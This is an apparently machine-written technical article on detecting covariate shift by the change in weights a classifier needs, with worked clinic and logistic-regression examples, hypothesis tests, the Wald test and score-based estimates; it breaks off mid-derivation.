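# Detecting covariate shift by the change in weights a classifier needs

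## What covariate shift is and what a detector has to decide

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as a diagnosis to a patient's record or "will cancel" to a subscriber's listening history. Its output depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which training sets so that the predictions fit a collection of labelled examples. The developer then applies the classifier to new inputs, usually with the weights frozen. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (Dockès, Varoquaux and Poline, 2021) distinguishes the source data, on which developers fit and evaluate a model, from the target data, on which people then use it. Accuracy on the source data reliably predicts accuracy on the target data only if both come from the same distribution.

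Covariate shift is one way in which target data can differ from the source data a classifier was trained on. "Covariate" is a statistical term for an input variable. Under covariate shift, the inputs arrive in different proportions, but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. An engineer can look for such a shift by comparing the target inputs with the source inputs. Another approach is to calculate how far the classifier's weights would have to move to fit the target data as well as possible, and raise an alarm if the distance is large. The two approaches can disagree because they measure different things.

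### Covariate, label and concept shift

Write $x$ for an input and $y$ for its label. The joint distribution of the two splits into a part for the inputs and a part for the labels given the inputs:

$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x)$$

In an imaginary clinic, a classifier predicts influenza from a single input, whether the patient has a fever. Of 1,000 patients in the source data, 200 have influenza, and 180 of those have a fever. Of the 800 without influenza, 80 have a fever. So 260 patients have a fever, and 69% of them have influenza. The classifier has two weights, which are the probabilities of influenza it reports for patients with and without a fever. The values that best fit the source data are 69% and 3%. The classifier predicts influenza when the probability exceeds one half, so it predicts influenza for every patient with a fever and misclassifies 100 of the 1,000 patients.

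Covariate shift changes $p(x)$ but does not change $p(y \mid x)$. Suppose the clinic's booking line begins to favour callers who report a fever, until half of all patients have one. The line selects only on fever, so a feverish patient is as likely to have influenza as before. Dockès and colleagues give a similar case, in which researchers discard scans based on how the image looks, regardless of the underlying tumour.

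Label shift changes how common each label is, $p(y)$, without changing $p(x \mid y)$. Suppose that in winter half of the patients now have influenza, but the illness looks the same, with fever in 90% of those who have it and 10% of the others. Half of all patients are again feverish, but this time 90% of the feverish ones have influenza.

Under concept shift, $p(y \mid x)$ changes. Another virus that also causes fever displaces much of the influenza. The clinic sees as many feverish patients as before, but now only 30% of them have influenza.

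| | Patients with fever | Influenza among patients with fever | Influenza among the rest | Error of the deployed classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 26% | 69% | 3% | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 50% | 69% | 3% | 17% |
| Label shift | 50% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Concept shift | 26% | 30% | 3% | 20% |

Label shift changes $p(y \mid x)$ too, as a comparison table in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) shows. Most label shifts therefore count as concept shift if concept shift is defined as any change in $p(y \mid x)$. The terminology is unsettled. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey, dates the first attempt to standardize it to 2012 and finds that new terms have accumulated since. Work on data streams often uses "concept drift" for any change in distribution, "real drift" for a change in $p(y \mid x)$, and "virtual drift" for a change in $p(x)$ only.

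Which kind of shift to expect depends on how the data arise. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) calls covariate shift the natural assumption when the input causes the label. At the clinic, the label causes the input, since illness causes fever, so the example of covariate shift had to involve the booking line. Real changes may fit neither pattern. In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) observe that an epidemic changes how common a disease is, while mutations and partly effective vaccines change its symptoms. Together, these changes break the assumptions of both covariate shift and label shift.

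### Three questions with different answers

A detector may be built to find out whether the inputs have changed, whether the classifier's error has risen, or whether other weights would now fit better. The clinic example shows that these changes do not always occur together. Under covariate shift, the error rises from 10% to 17% because the clinic sees more of the patients who are hard to classify, but the best-fitting weights are still 69% and 3%, so retraining would not help. Under label shift, the error rate stays the same, but the reported probabilities are now wrong and should be 90% and 10%. Under concept shift, the inputs look the same as before, but the error has doubled and the weight for feverish patients should fall by 39 points.

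Covariate shift can also require very different weights. *On the Change of Decision Boundaries and Loss in Learning* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with two input numbers between −1 and 1, where the label is the sign of their product. The first number is always negative in the source data and always positive in the target data. A classifier that can only draw a straight line fits the source data perfectly by predicting "plus" when the second number is negative. The same rule is wrong on every target input, so the classifier has to reverse its answers even though $p(y \mid x)$ has not changed. A classifier flexible enough to represent the product would not have needed new weights, and much of the theory of best-fitting weights depends on this flexibility.

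Many input changes do no harm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then tested whether various clearly visible corruptions of the images raised its error by 10%. Only one corruption, moving the digit within the frame, was consistently harmful, and it is arguably the mildest to the human eye. Harmful shift, meaning shift that raises the deployed classifier's error on the target data, therefore includes only some covariate shifts, and it can also include label shift and concept shift. Still, changing the inputs alone often does harm. When Hinder and colleagues did so on eleven datasets with eight types of classifier, accuracy fell in nearly every combination.

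Hinder and colleagues proved a condition under which a rising error is the right signal to retrain. If the lowest loss that any setting of the weights can reach is the same before and after the change, the trained classifier's loss rises exactly when retraining would help, given enough data and a learning algorithm that finds the best setting in the limit. If the lowest reachable loss changes, the error can rise when retraining would not help, or fail to rise when it would. The clinic's booking line is an example of the first case, because the best possible error there rose to 17% along with the actual error. A measure of weight change is attractive because it bears directly on whether retraining would help, though it is a poor guide to whether patients are getting worse predictions.

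### What the operator knows at deployment

If the true label arrives soon after each prediction, the operator can count errors, refit the weights, and address all three questions by direct measurement. Often the label arrives late. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) lists fraud, which a bank may confirm only after an investigation or a chargeback, and loan default, which shows months after the lending decision. With late labels, the operator can make the same measurements for a period that has already passed. In other settings, labels may never arrive. *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors* (Cobb and Van Looveren, 2022) uses the example of a model that identifies skin lesions, and notes that nobody would need to predict the labels if they were available.

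Without target labels, the operator can still get somewhere with labelled source data and an assumption. Under covariate shift, the error on the target data is an average over source examples, each multiplied by the density ratio, which is how much more likely its input is under the target distribution than under the source:

$$R_T(f) = \mathbb{E}_S\!\left[\frac{p_T(x)}{p_S(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq y]\right]$$

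Here $R_T(f)$ is the error of classifier $f$ on the target distribution, $\mathbb{E}_S$ is an average over the source distribution, and the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. At the clinic, each feverish source patient counts 1.92 times and each of the others 0.68 times. The 80 mistakes on feverish patients and 20 on the rest then count as about 167 in 1,000, the 17% in the table. The same reweighting also gives the classifier weights that fit the target data best. Reweighting fails where the source data contain no examples of some target inputs. Dockès and colleagues point out that no reweighting can make a dataset of men represent a population that includes women.

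When the source data are private or lost, an operator who has only the classifier's weights can still compute predictions and gradients on target inputs. Judging whether these predictions and gradients are unusual requires a stored record of what they looked like on the source data.

The error estimate from the reweighting formula depends on the assumption of covariate shift. Half of the clinic's patients are feverish under both covariate shift and label shift, so the inputs are identical, yet the error is 17% in one case and 10% in the other. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and of the target inputs, nobody can determine an arbitrary classifier's target accuracy unless further assumptions pin down a single $p(y \mid x)$ for the target. Assuming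 covariate shift does so wherever the source inputs cover the target inputs, and assuming label shift does so too but gives a different answer.

Unlabelled data cannot reveal concept shift that leaves $p(x)$ unchanged. In the clinic with the new virus, the proportion of feverish patients is still 26%. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) explains that, without an assumption linking source and target, more unlabelled inputs improve the estimate of $p(x)$ but give no information about how labels depend on those inputs. This limit also applies to weight-based detectors, so one that estimates the needed weight change without new labels relies instead on an assumption about $p(y \mid x)$.

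Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, state that covariate shift is the only kind of shift identifiable without labels. That seems too strong, since Cobb and Van Looveren note that label shift is also detectable when one can assume that the shift is of that kind. Label shift also usually changes the distribution of the inputs, so comparing inputs will often detect it, although the operator cannot determine from the comparison which kind of shift has occurred.

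Leest and colleagues measured how much error a wrong assumption causes. They used a classifier that predicts which subscribers will leave a music service, and estimated its F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances missed cases against false ones) by reweighting source examples. When subscribers really had become less active, the estimate was off by 0.01 on average, compared with 0.12 for assuming no change. Then they simulated a broken database join that recorded zero activity for a random half of the rows. The inputs again showed low activity, but many of these subscribers were as active as before and no more likely to leave. The reweighted estimate was now off by 0.16, compared with 0.09 for assuming no change.

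### Alarms as hypothesis tests

Two samples from the same distribution never look quite alike, so a detector needs a rule for how much difference to tolerate. Statisticians frame the rule as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is the claim that nothing of interest has happened, and an alarm is a rejection of it. Each of the three questions has its own null hypothesis: that source and target inputs have the same distribution; that the error has not risen; that the deployed weights still fit the target data best. Podkopaev and Ramdas build a tolerance $\varepsilon$ into the second, so that small increases do not count:

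$$H_0: R_T(f) \le R_S(f) + \varepsilon$$

Suppose the clinic knows that the source error is 10% and obtains labels for 100 new patients, and the classifier gets 17 of them wrong. If the error rate were still 10%, the probability of 17 or more mistakes would be about 2%, which is the p-value. If the clinic raises an alarm at 16 or more mistakes, its false-alarm rate, the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is true, is 4%. Power is the probability of an alarm when the null hypothesis is false. If the error rate has risen to 17%, the power of this rule is only about 60%. With 400 patients and a similar false-alarm rate, the power exceeds 95%. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence that nothing is wrong when the sample is small, and the sample size a detector needs is one of the main ways to compare it with others. Ginsberg and colleagues report that an established test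 on a classifier's outputs needed roughly 200 images to identify several artificial shifts, and present their own test as useful with as few as ten examples.

Given a large enough sample, a test of whether two input distributions are identical will reject over differences that don't matter. For example, the skin-lesion model of Cobb and Van Looveren is used on patients whose ages vary with the time of day. Its training data cover all ages, so this variation does no harm, but a strict test of equality would flag it as a shift.

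These figures hold for one test on one batch. A deployed classifier receives data continuously, and an operator who runs an independent test every week at a 5% false-alarm rate has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm within a year. In a simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas, a standard confidence bound set to a 10% error rate kept to that rate when checked once, but soon exceeded it when checked after each new observation. Dividing the permitted error among all the checks restores the guarantee but reduces the test's power. They propose bounds that hold at all times simultaneously, which keeps the probability of ever raising a false alarm below a chosen level $\delta$. Their method raises an alarm when the lower bound on the target error exceeds the upper bound on the source error plus the tolerance.

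Over a long deployment, an operator may accept an occasional false alarm and prefer to control how often they occur. The usual measures are then the average run length (the expected time to a false alarm) and the detection delay (the time from a real change to the alarm). A longer average run length generally means a longer detection delay. Cobb and Van Looveren found that many published detectors don't control this trade-off, because they take a threshold meant for testing a single batch and apply it to overlapping windows of data, where successive results are strongly correlated. In their experiments, false alarms were then orders of magnitude rarer than the nominal limit allowed. A detector with so strict a threshold also misses real shifts that it could have caught.

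## When covariate shift changes the weights a classifier needs

A weight-based detector tests whether the deployed weights still fit the target data best. Under covariate shift they often do, even when the inputs have changed greatly. This depends mainly on whether the classifier can represent the true label probabilities and whether the source data included the kinds of input in the target data.

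### Best-fitting weights and the needed weight change

Write $\theta$ for the list of weights and $f_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the classifier gives to label $y$ for input $x$. The usual training loss for such a classifier is the log loss, $-\log f_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is small when the actual label had a high predicted probability. The expected loss on the target distribution is

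$$L_T(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_T\!\left[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The best-fitting weights for the target are the settings that minimise $L_T$. If $\Theta_T$ is the set of all such settings and $\theta_0$ are the deployed weights, the needed weight change is the distance from $\theta_0$ to the nearest member of the set:

$$\Delta_T(\theta_0) = \min_{\theta \in \Theta_T} \lVert \theta_0 - \theta \rVert$$

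The definition refers to the nearest member because several settings of the weights can fit equally well. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (Ge, Tang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of phase retrieval, a regression problem in which the output depends on the square of a weighted sum of the inputs. Reversing the sign of every weight doesn't change the predictions. A detector that measured the distance to the reversed weights would report a large change when none was needed.

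Ge and colleagues work mostly with a related quantity, the excess risk, which is the loss at the current weights minus the lowest loss any weights can reach. It measures how much refitting would lower the loss. The needed weight change is zero exactly when the excess risk is zero, but otherwise the two can differ greatly. Where the loss is nearly flat, the needed change may be large even though it would lower the loss only slightly.

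Deployed weights are fit to a limited number of training examples, so they are rarely the exact best fit even for the source data. As a result, $\Delta_T$ is usually slightly above zero even without a shift. To separate this error from the effect of the shift, we can first assume unlimited data and ask whether the shift changes the best-fitting weights.

### Why a well-specified classifier keeps its weights

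The basic result comes from Shimodaira (2000), *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*, which considers a sample whose inputs are distributed differently from those of the whole population, as often happens in surveys. Ordinary maximum likelihood minimises the average log loss on the source examples, counting each equally. In the limit of large samples, this is the best choice if the model is well-specified, meaning that some setting of its weights reproduces the true label probabilities. If the model is misspecified, the best choice in that limit is to multiply each example's loss by the density ratio.

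Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, a set of course slides on covariate shift, give a short proof that a well-specified model keeps its best-fitting weights. Take a single input $x$ and average the log loss over the labels it might have. The result splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \mid x}\!\left[-\log f_\theta(y \mid x)\right] = H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,f_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

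The entropy $H$ reflects how uncertain the label is given the input, and the weights do not affect it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and is zero exactly when the two agree. Suppose that weights $\theta^*$ give the true probabilities at every input. They then minimize the loss at each input, so they also minimize the average loss, however often each input occurs. Covariate shift changes only how often each input occurs, so $\theta^*$ remains a best fit.

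This is why the booking line in the clinic example did not change the best-fitting weights. The classifier had one weight for each group of patients, so it could match both probabilities exactly.

No single set of weights makes a misspecified model fit best at every input. The best-fitting weights are a compromise in which more error on one group of inputs allows less error on another, and the best compromise depends on how common each group is. At the weights that best fit the source data, the gradients of the loss on different examples average to zero. When the proportions of the groups change, the average is generally no longer zero, and it can be used to estimate, with little computation, the direction in which the weights should move.

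A misspecified classifier's best fit can stay the same after a covariate shift by coincidence. Suppose an input takes the value 0, 1 or 2, the probability of a positive label is 0.1 at 0 and 0.5 at both 1 and 2, and the classifier reports the same probability for every input. If the shift replaces many of the 1s with 2s but leaves the share of 0s unchanged, the best single probability doesn't change.

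Kato and Kawarazaki (2019), in *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data*, built a statistical test on this asymmetry. They assume that the inputs have shifted and that $p(y \mid x)$ has not. They fit a linear regression to labelled source data twice, once with equal weights and once with each example weighted by an estimated density ratio. If the two sets of coefficients differ by more than sampling error can explain, the linear model must be misspecified. Otherwise, the model may be correct, or it may be wrong in a way that this shift does not expose. Used as a shift detector, the same procedure would fail on a well-specified model, because even a large covariate shift would not make it raise an alarm more often than its false-alarm rate.

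### A misspecified classifier with three possible inputs

Take the same three inputs and probabilities, and a more useful classifier. Logistic regression with an intercept $a$ and a slope $b$ predicts

$$f(y = 1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a + bx)}}$$

The sum $a + bx$ is the log-odds of a positive label, which is 0 when the probability is one half and −2.20 when it is 0.1. Suppose the source data contain $x = 0$ and $x = 1$ equally often. The best fit has log-odds of −2.20 at $x = 0$ and 0 at $x = 1$, so the intercept $a$ is −2.20 and the slope $b$ is 2.20. These weights give exactly the right probabilities on the source data.

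Now suppose the target data contain 1s and 2s in equal numbers. Both have a probability of one half, so the log-odds should be 0 at each, and the only line through these two points has an intercept and slope of 0. The needed weight change is the distance from (−2.20, 2.20) to (0, 0), which is 3.11.

If the operator keeps the source weights, the classifier still reports the correct probability at 1 but reports 0.9 at 2, where the true probability is 0.5. The average log loss on the target is 0.949, compared with 0.693 for the best-fitting weights. Accuracy is 50% with either set of weights, because the labels are coin flips at both inputs. A monitor that counted mistakes would show the error rate rising from 30% on the source to 50% on the target, and refitting would not lower it. Refitting would still matter to anyone who acts on the reported probabilities, such as a doctor who orders treatment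 only when the probability is above 80%.

The classifier fits the source data perfectly, so no check on those data could have revealed the problem. Shimodaira's result therefore applies to a model only if the model is well-specified over source and target inputs together. Kato and Kawarazaki make the same point about older specification tests, which require the errors to average zero only on the training distribution. Their own definition requires the errors to average zero under every distribution of the inputs.

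In the example, the model is misspecified and the target data include an input, 2, that never occurs in the source data. To separate these two factors, we can make 0, 1 and 2 account for 45%, 45% and 10% of the source and 10%, 45% and 45% of the target. The best-fitting intercept and slope are then −1.74 and 1.34 on the source, and −0.87 and 0.52 on the target. The weights still have to change by 1.20, so misspecification is enough to cause a change even when the source covers every target input.

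| Classifier | Source shares of 0, 1, 2 | Target shares of 0, 1, 2 | Best fit on source | Best fit on target | Needed change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept and slope | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0%, 50%, 50% | −2.20, 2.20 | 0, 0 | 3.11 |
| Intercept and slope | 45%, 45%, 10% | 10%, 45%, 45% | −1.74, 1.34 | −0.87, 0.52 | 1.20 |
| One weight per value | 45%, 45%, 10% | 10%, 45%, 45% | −2.20, 0, 0 | −2.20, 0, 0 | 0 |
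| One weight per value | 50%, 50%, 0% | 0%, 50%, 50% | −2.20, 0, any | any, 0, 0 | size of the deployed third weight |

*The needed changes assume that the deployed weights are a best fit for the source data.*

### Target inputs that the source data lack

The classifier in the lower half of the table has a separate weight for each value of $x$, equal to the log-odds at that value. It can represent any probabilities, so it is well-specified. When all three values occur in the source data, covariate shift does not change the weights it needs. When the source has no 2s, the weights for 0 and 1 are still right, but the source loss does not depend on the third weight, so its deployed value depends on the training procedure. A starting value of 0 happens to be correct, and no change is needed. If the weight starts at 3, the classifier assigns a probability of 0.95 to every 2, and the needed weight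 change is 3.

So a well-specified model always has some weights that fit both source and target, but the deployed weights may not be those weights. Either of two further conditions guarantees that the deployed weights fit both. One is overlap, meaning that every input that can occur in the target can also occur in the source. A well-specified model that fits the source best gives the true probabilities at every source input, and with overlap this includes every target input. Some papers make overlap part of the definition of covariate shift, including *Information Geometrically Generalized Covariate Shift Adaptation* (Kimura and Hino, 2023).

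The other condition is that the source data determine the weights uniquely. Feng and Tian describe this as good curvature, meaning the source loss rises in every direction away from the true weights. A well-specified model can then extrapolate. Suppose the true probability at 2 were 0.9 instead of 0.5. Logistic regression trained only on 0s and 1s would still have an intercept of −2.20 and a slope of 2.20, but both would be exactly right for the target. The needed weight change would be 0 instead of 3.11, even though the source data and the target inputs are the same as before. The operator would need labels for the 2s, or an assumption about them, to know which case applies.

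Ben-David gives an extreme example in a chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). Inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the label depends only on the 100th decimal digit. The source contains only inputs with label 1, and the target contains only inputs with label 0. The classifier chooses a cut-off and predicts one label above it and the other below. Predicting 1 everywhere is perfect on the source and wrong on every target input, although $p(y \mid x)$ is the same in both. The two sets of inputs are so finely interleaved that every interval has the same probability under both. A test that compares the inputs by intervals would find no difference, and Ben-David notes that unlabelled target inputs would not help the learner.

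This case resembles the one from Hinder and colleagues, where a straight-line classifier had to reverse its answers. In both cases, the classifier is too simple and the source lacks the target inputs. Reweighting cannot help in either case because the density ratio is infinite at inputs the source never produces.

### What finite samples and penalties change

With limited data, the deployed weights of a well-specified classifier miss the true weights by some random error. Ge and colleagues worked out how much this error costs on the target. For $n$ source examples, the excess risk of ordinary maximum likelihood is at most about

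$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\right)}{n}$$

up to a constant and a logarithmic factor. $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information matrices for the source and the target. They describe how sharply the expected loss curves upward around the true weights. The inverse of $\mathcal{I}_S$, divided by $n$, gives the size of the errors in the estimated weights, and $\mathcal{I}_T$ converts these errors into loss on the target. The trace, Tr, adds up the result over all directions. The bound requires a smooth loss with a single minimum and a sufficiently large sample, but it does not require a bounded density ratio. Ge and colleagues also proved that no other method of fitting the source data can do better by more than a constant factor. Shimodaira had shown the optimality of maximum likelihood only for large samples and only among weighted versions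 of the likelihood.

In linear regression with $d$ independent inputs of unit variance, the trace is $d$ before any shift. If the means of the inputs move by a vector $\alpha$, it becomes $\lVert\alpha\rVert^2 + d$. With ten inputs that each move by three standard deviations, the trace rises from 10 to 100, so the expected loss from the same errors in the weights is ten times as large. The shift changes neither the true weights nor the deployed ones, so a detector that measures the plain distance between them would not register this increase.

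Random error also affects measured weight changes. If an operator refits the weight for $x = 1$ on fresh data with 50 examples at that input, the estimated log-odds have a standard error of about 0.28. Two independent estimates will typically differ by about 0.4 even when the true value is the same. An alarm threshold has to allow for this error, and the allowance depends on the target inputs, because the weight for a value that has become rare is poorly estimated.

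Estimating the target's best-fitting weights by reweighting the source examples adds noise, because a few examples with large density ratios can dominate the fit. Ge and colleagues show that, for a well-specified model, the bound on the excess risk of the reweighted fit is never lower than the bound for the unweighted fit. For samples of moderate size, Shimodaira recommends a compromise between weighting all examples equally and reweighting them fully. Kimura and Hino describe one version, which raises each density ratio to a power between 0 and 1. This shrinks the large ratios, which reduces the noise but adds some bias.

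Dockès and colleagues saw both effects in health data from the UK Biobank. They trained classifiers on 90,000 participants to predict who smoked, then tested them on 9,000 others with a different distribution of ages. Reweighting by the density ratio improved a linear model but slightly worsened gradient boosting, a flexible method that combines many decision trees. Gradient boosting was more accurate than the linear model with or without the shift. The theory predicts this pattern if the linear model was misspecified and the flexible one was close to well-specified, so that reweighting only added noise to the flexible model.

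Most training procedures also include regularisation, a penalty that keeps the weights small. This penalty can make the fitted weights change under covariate shift even when the model is well-specified and the source covers the target. For example, in the classifier with one weight per value, the true log-odds for $x = 0$ are −2.20. Suppose the penalty adds 0.005 times the square of that weight to the average loss. If half of the inputs are 0s, the best penalised value is −1.84. If only 5% are 0s, they contribute less to the average loss, so the penalty has more effect and the best value is −0.92. A detector that compares penalised fits would register a change of 0.92, although $p(y \mid x)$ is the same and the classifier can represent it exactly.

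The penalty also sets the weights that the data leave undetermined, usually to zero. In the three-value example, zero happens to be the right log-odds for $x = 2$. If the true probability there were 0.9, the right weight would be 2.20, but a penalty would keep it at zero.

Some very flexible methods need a penalty. Kernel ridge regression, for example, fits functions from an infinite-dimensional family and penalises the complicated ones. Ge and colleagues report an earlier finding that, for this method under covariate shift, the unweighted fit can be suboptimal and a reweighted fit with the largest density ratios cut off can be optimal. Their own result that ordinary maximum likelihood is enough applies to models with a fixed number of weights.

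### How much a small misspecification matters

Real classifiers are seldom exactly well-specified. Ge and colleagues argue that large modern models are expressive enough to come close, so the well-specified theory applies approximately. Whether very large networks behave this way is an empirical question, but theory can be used to work out how close a model must be to well-specified for the approximation to hold.

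*Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies the question for regression with squared error. It assumes that some predictor in the available family is within $\varepsilon$ of the truth at every input, and that no input is more than $C$ times as likely under the target as under the source. That predictor has a squared error of at most $\varepsilon^2$ on any target. But the predictor that fits the source best can have a target error of almost $C\varepsilon^2$, even with infinite source data. The paper calls this misspecification amplification.

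For example, let $\varepsilon$ be 0.1 and $C$ be 25, and let the family contain two predictors. The first is off by 0.1 everywhere. The second is exactly right on 96% of the source inputs and off by 0.5 on the remaining 4%. Both have a mean squared error of 0.01 on the source, so a negligible difference can lead to the second being chosen. If the target consists only of inputs from the 4%, the second predictor's squared error is 0.25, while the first's is still 0.01.

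Amortila and colleagues also proved that the target error of the ordinary fit is at most a constant times $C\varepsilon^2$, plus a term that shrinks as the sample grows. An approximately well-specified model therefore has a small target error, given a large enough sample, if $\varepsilon$ is small compared with $1/\sqrt{C}$. This supports the argument of Ge and colleagues for mild shifts but limits it for strong ones, where $C$ is large and a misspecification unnoticed on the source data may cause most of the target error.

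Their remedy, disagreement-based regression, changes how the predictor is chosen in the first place. It compares each candidate $f$ with every rival $g$, but only on source examples where their predictions differ by at least a threshold $\tau$, and picks the candidate whose worst comparison is least bad:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_{f}\,\max_{g}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|f(x_i) - g(x_i)| \ge \tau\,\big]\Big[(f(x_i) - y_i)^2 - (g(x_i) - y_i)^2\Big]$$

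With $\tau$ set to at least $3\varepsilon$, the comparison in the example leaves out the 96% of inputs where the two predictors differ by only 0.1. On the rest, the predictor that is off by 0.5 has a clearly larger error. In the limit of large samples, the target error is then at most a constant times $\varepsilon^2$, whatever the value of $C$, and the method needs no information about the target. The proof covers finite families of predictors and assumes that one of them is close to the truth everywhere. If it is close only on average over the source inputs, no method that picks a predictor from the family can avoid the amplification.

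A classifier can thus need new weights because of the training objective, not only because of the limits of the model. In the example with two predictors, the family contained a predictor that was accurate enough for both source and target, but least squares on the source data did not favor it.

### What silence and an alarm can mean

A weight-based detector may raise no alarm under any amount of covariate shift. If the classifier is well-specified and the source data cover the target inputs, the weights it needs stay the same however far the inputs move, though its error may still rise, as it did at the clinic. The detector may also raise no alarm because the shift happens to leave a misspecified model's best-fitting weights unchanged, or because the target sample is too small to reveal a real change. When the sample is large enough, the absence of an alarm is evidence that refitting the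 same classifier to the target would gain little, but the tenfold difference in loss in the regression example is a reason to check the loss as well as the distance between the weights.

Under covariate shift proper, where $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same, an alarm has fewer possible explanations. Apart from sampling error and the effect of a penalty, either the classifier cannot represent $p(y \mid x)$ across the old and new inputs together, or the source data left some of its weights undetermined. Labelled target examples help in both cases. A more flexible classifier helps only in the first case and may make the second worse, because it has more weights that the source data could leave undetermined.

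Concept shift can raise the same alarm, and so can label shift when it changes $p(y \mid x)$. If the operator has target labels and the source and target inputs overlap, a third fit can separate these causes from covariate shift. The operator fits the classifier to the source data, to the source data reweighted by the density ratio, and to the labelled target data. Under covariate shift, the last two fits agree up to sampling error, even if the model is misspecified. If they clearly differ, $p(y \mid x)$ has changed, provided that the density ratio is accurate and all three fits use the same penalty.

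## Measuring the weight change when new labels are available

An operator who has labels for the target inputs can refit the classifier and compare the change in its weights with the sampling error. A method that needs less computation uses the gradient of the loss to estimate how refitting would change the weights.

### Refitting and the Wald test

Let $\hat\theta_S$ be the weights fitted to $n_S$ source examples, and $\hat\theta_T$ the weights fitted to $n_T$ labelled target examples. The Wald test, a standard statistical test, scales the squared difference between them by its covariance:

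$$W = (\hat\theta_T - \hat\theta_S)^\top \left(\frac{V_S}{n_S} + \frac{V_T}{n_T}\right)^{-1} (\hat\theta_T - \hat\theta_S)$$

The matrices $V_S/n_S$ and $V_T/n_T$ describe how much each set of fitted weights varies from sample to sample. Under the null hypothesis that both distributions have the same best-fitting weights, $W$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per weight when the samples are large.

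With a single weight, $W$ is the squared difference divided by its variance. In the classifier with one weight per value, two estimates of the log-odds at $x = 1$, each from 50 examples, typically differ by about 0.4 by chance. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, an alarm requires $W$ to exceed 3.84, which means a difference of at least 0.78. If the source estimate is 50%, the target estimate has to rise to 69% or fall to 31% to raise an alarm.

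The covariance comes from the data to which the operator fitted the weights:

$$V = H^{-1} J H^{-1}$$

Here $H$ is the average curvature of the log loss at the fitted weights, and $J$ is the covariance of its gradient across examples. If the classifier is well-specified, both equal the Fisher information matrix, so $V$ is the inverse of that matrix. If the classifier is misspecified, using this inverse as $V$ gives the wrong false-alarm rate. The full formula is safer for covariate shift because only a misspecified classifier needs new weights when the source covers the target inputs.

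Scaling by the covariance can matter more than the distance itself. The logistic regression whose source and target both contain 0s, 1s and 2s needs an intercept 0.87 higher and a slope 0.82 lower. With 100 labelled target examples and a very large source sample, the standard errors are 0.44 for the intercept and 0.30 for the slope. The two errors have a correlation of −0.89, because a line that starts too high can still pass near most of the data if it rises too slowly. The needed change also pairs a higher intercept with a lower slope, so it is hard to tell from noise, and the test has only about a 75% chance of detecting it at a 5% false-alarm rate. If both weights had to rise instead, with the same total distance, the signal in $W$ would be more than ten times as strong.

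To use the Wald test, the operator has to refit the classifier for every comparison and needs enough target labels to do so. The test also assumes a unique best fit, which neural networks generally lack.

### What the gradient shows without refitting

The score vector is the gradient of the log-likelihood of one labelled example with respect to the weights:

$$s(\theta; x, y) = \nabla_\theta \log f_\theta(y \mid x)$$

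An example's score vector points in the direction the weights should move to make that example's label more probable. The score vectors of the source examples average to zero at the weights that best fit the source data. On the target data, the average at the deployed weights is zero if those weights are still a best fit. If the loss has a single minimum and no other flat points, as in logistic regression with enough variety in the inputs, the average is zero only if the deployed weights best fit the target data.

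The clinic example shows how this differs from counting mistakes. If the classifier's two weights are the log-odds of influenza for patients with and without a fever, each component of the mean score is the share of patients in the corresponding group multiplied by the gap between their true and reported probabilities of influenza.

| | Mean score, fever | Mean score, no fever | Error of the deployed classifier |
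|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| Covariate shift | 0 | 0 | 17% |
| Label shift | 0.10 | 0.04 | 10% |
| Concept shift | −0.10 | 0 | 20% |

Label shift moves the mean score but not the error, and covariate shift does the opposite.

The mean score can also be turned into an estimate of the weight change. Near a minimum the loss is roughly quadratic, so dividing the gradient by the curvature gives the distance to the minimum. With several weights, the division becomes multiplication by the inverse of the target information matrix $\mathcal{I}_T$, calculated at the deployed weights $\theta_0$:

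$$\widehat{\Delta\theta} = \mathcal{I}_T^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}_T[s(\theta_0; x, y)]$$

Consider the logistic regression trained on 0s and 1s, with an intercept of −2.20 and a slope of 2.20, that now meets equal numbers of 1s and 2s. Its score vector is $(y - f)(1, x)$, where $f$ is the reported probability of a positive label. At $x = 1$ the classifier correctly reports 0.5, so the mean score there is zero. At $x = 2$ it reports 0.9 when the truth is 0.5, so the mean score is −0.4 times (1, 2), or (−0.4, −0.8). Averaging over the two inputs gives (−0.2, −0.4). The information matrix and the resulting estimate are

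$$\mathcal{I}_T = \begin{pmatrix} 0.170 & 0.215 \\ 0.215 & 0.305 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \widehat{\Delta\theta} = (4.44,\ -4.44)$$

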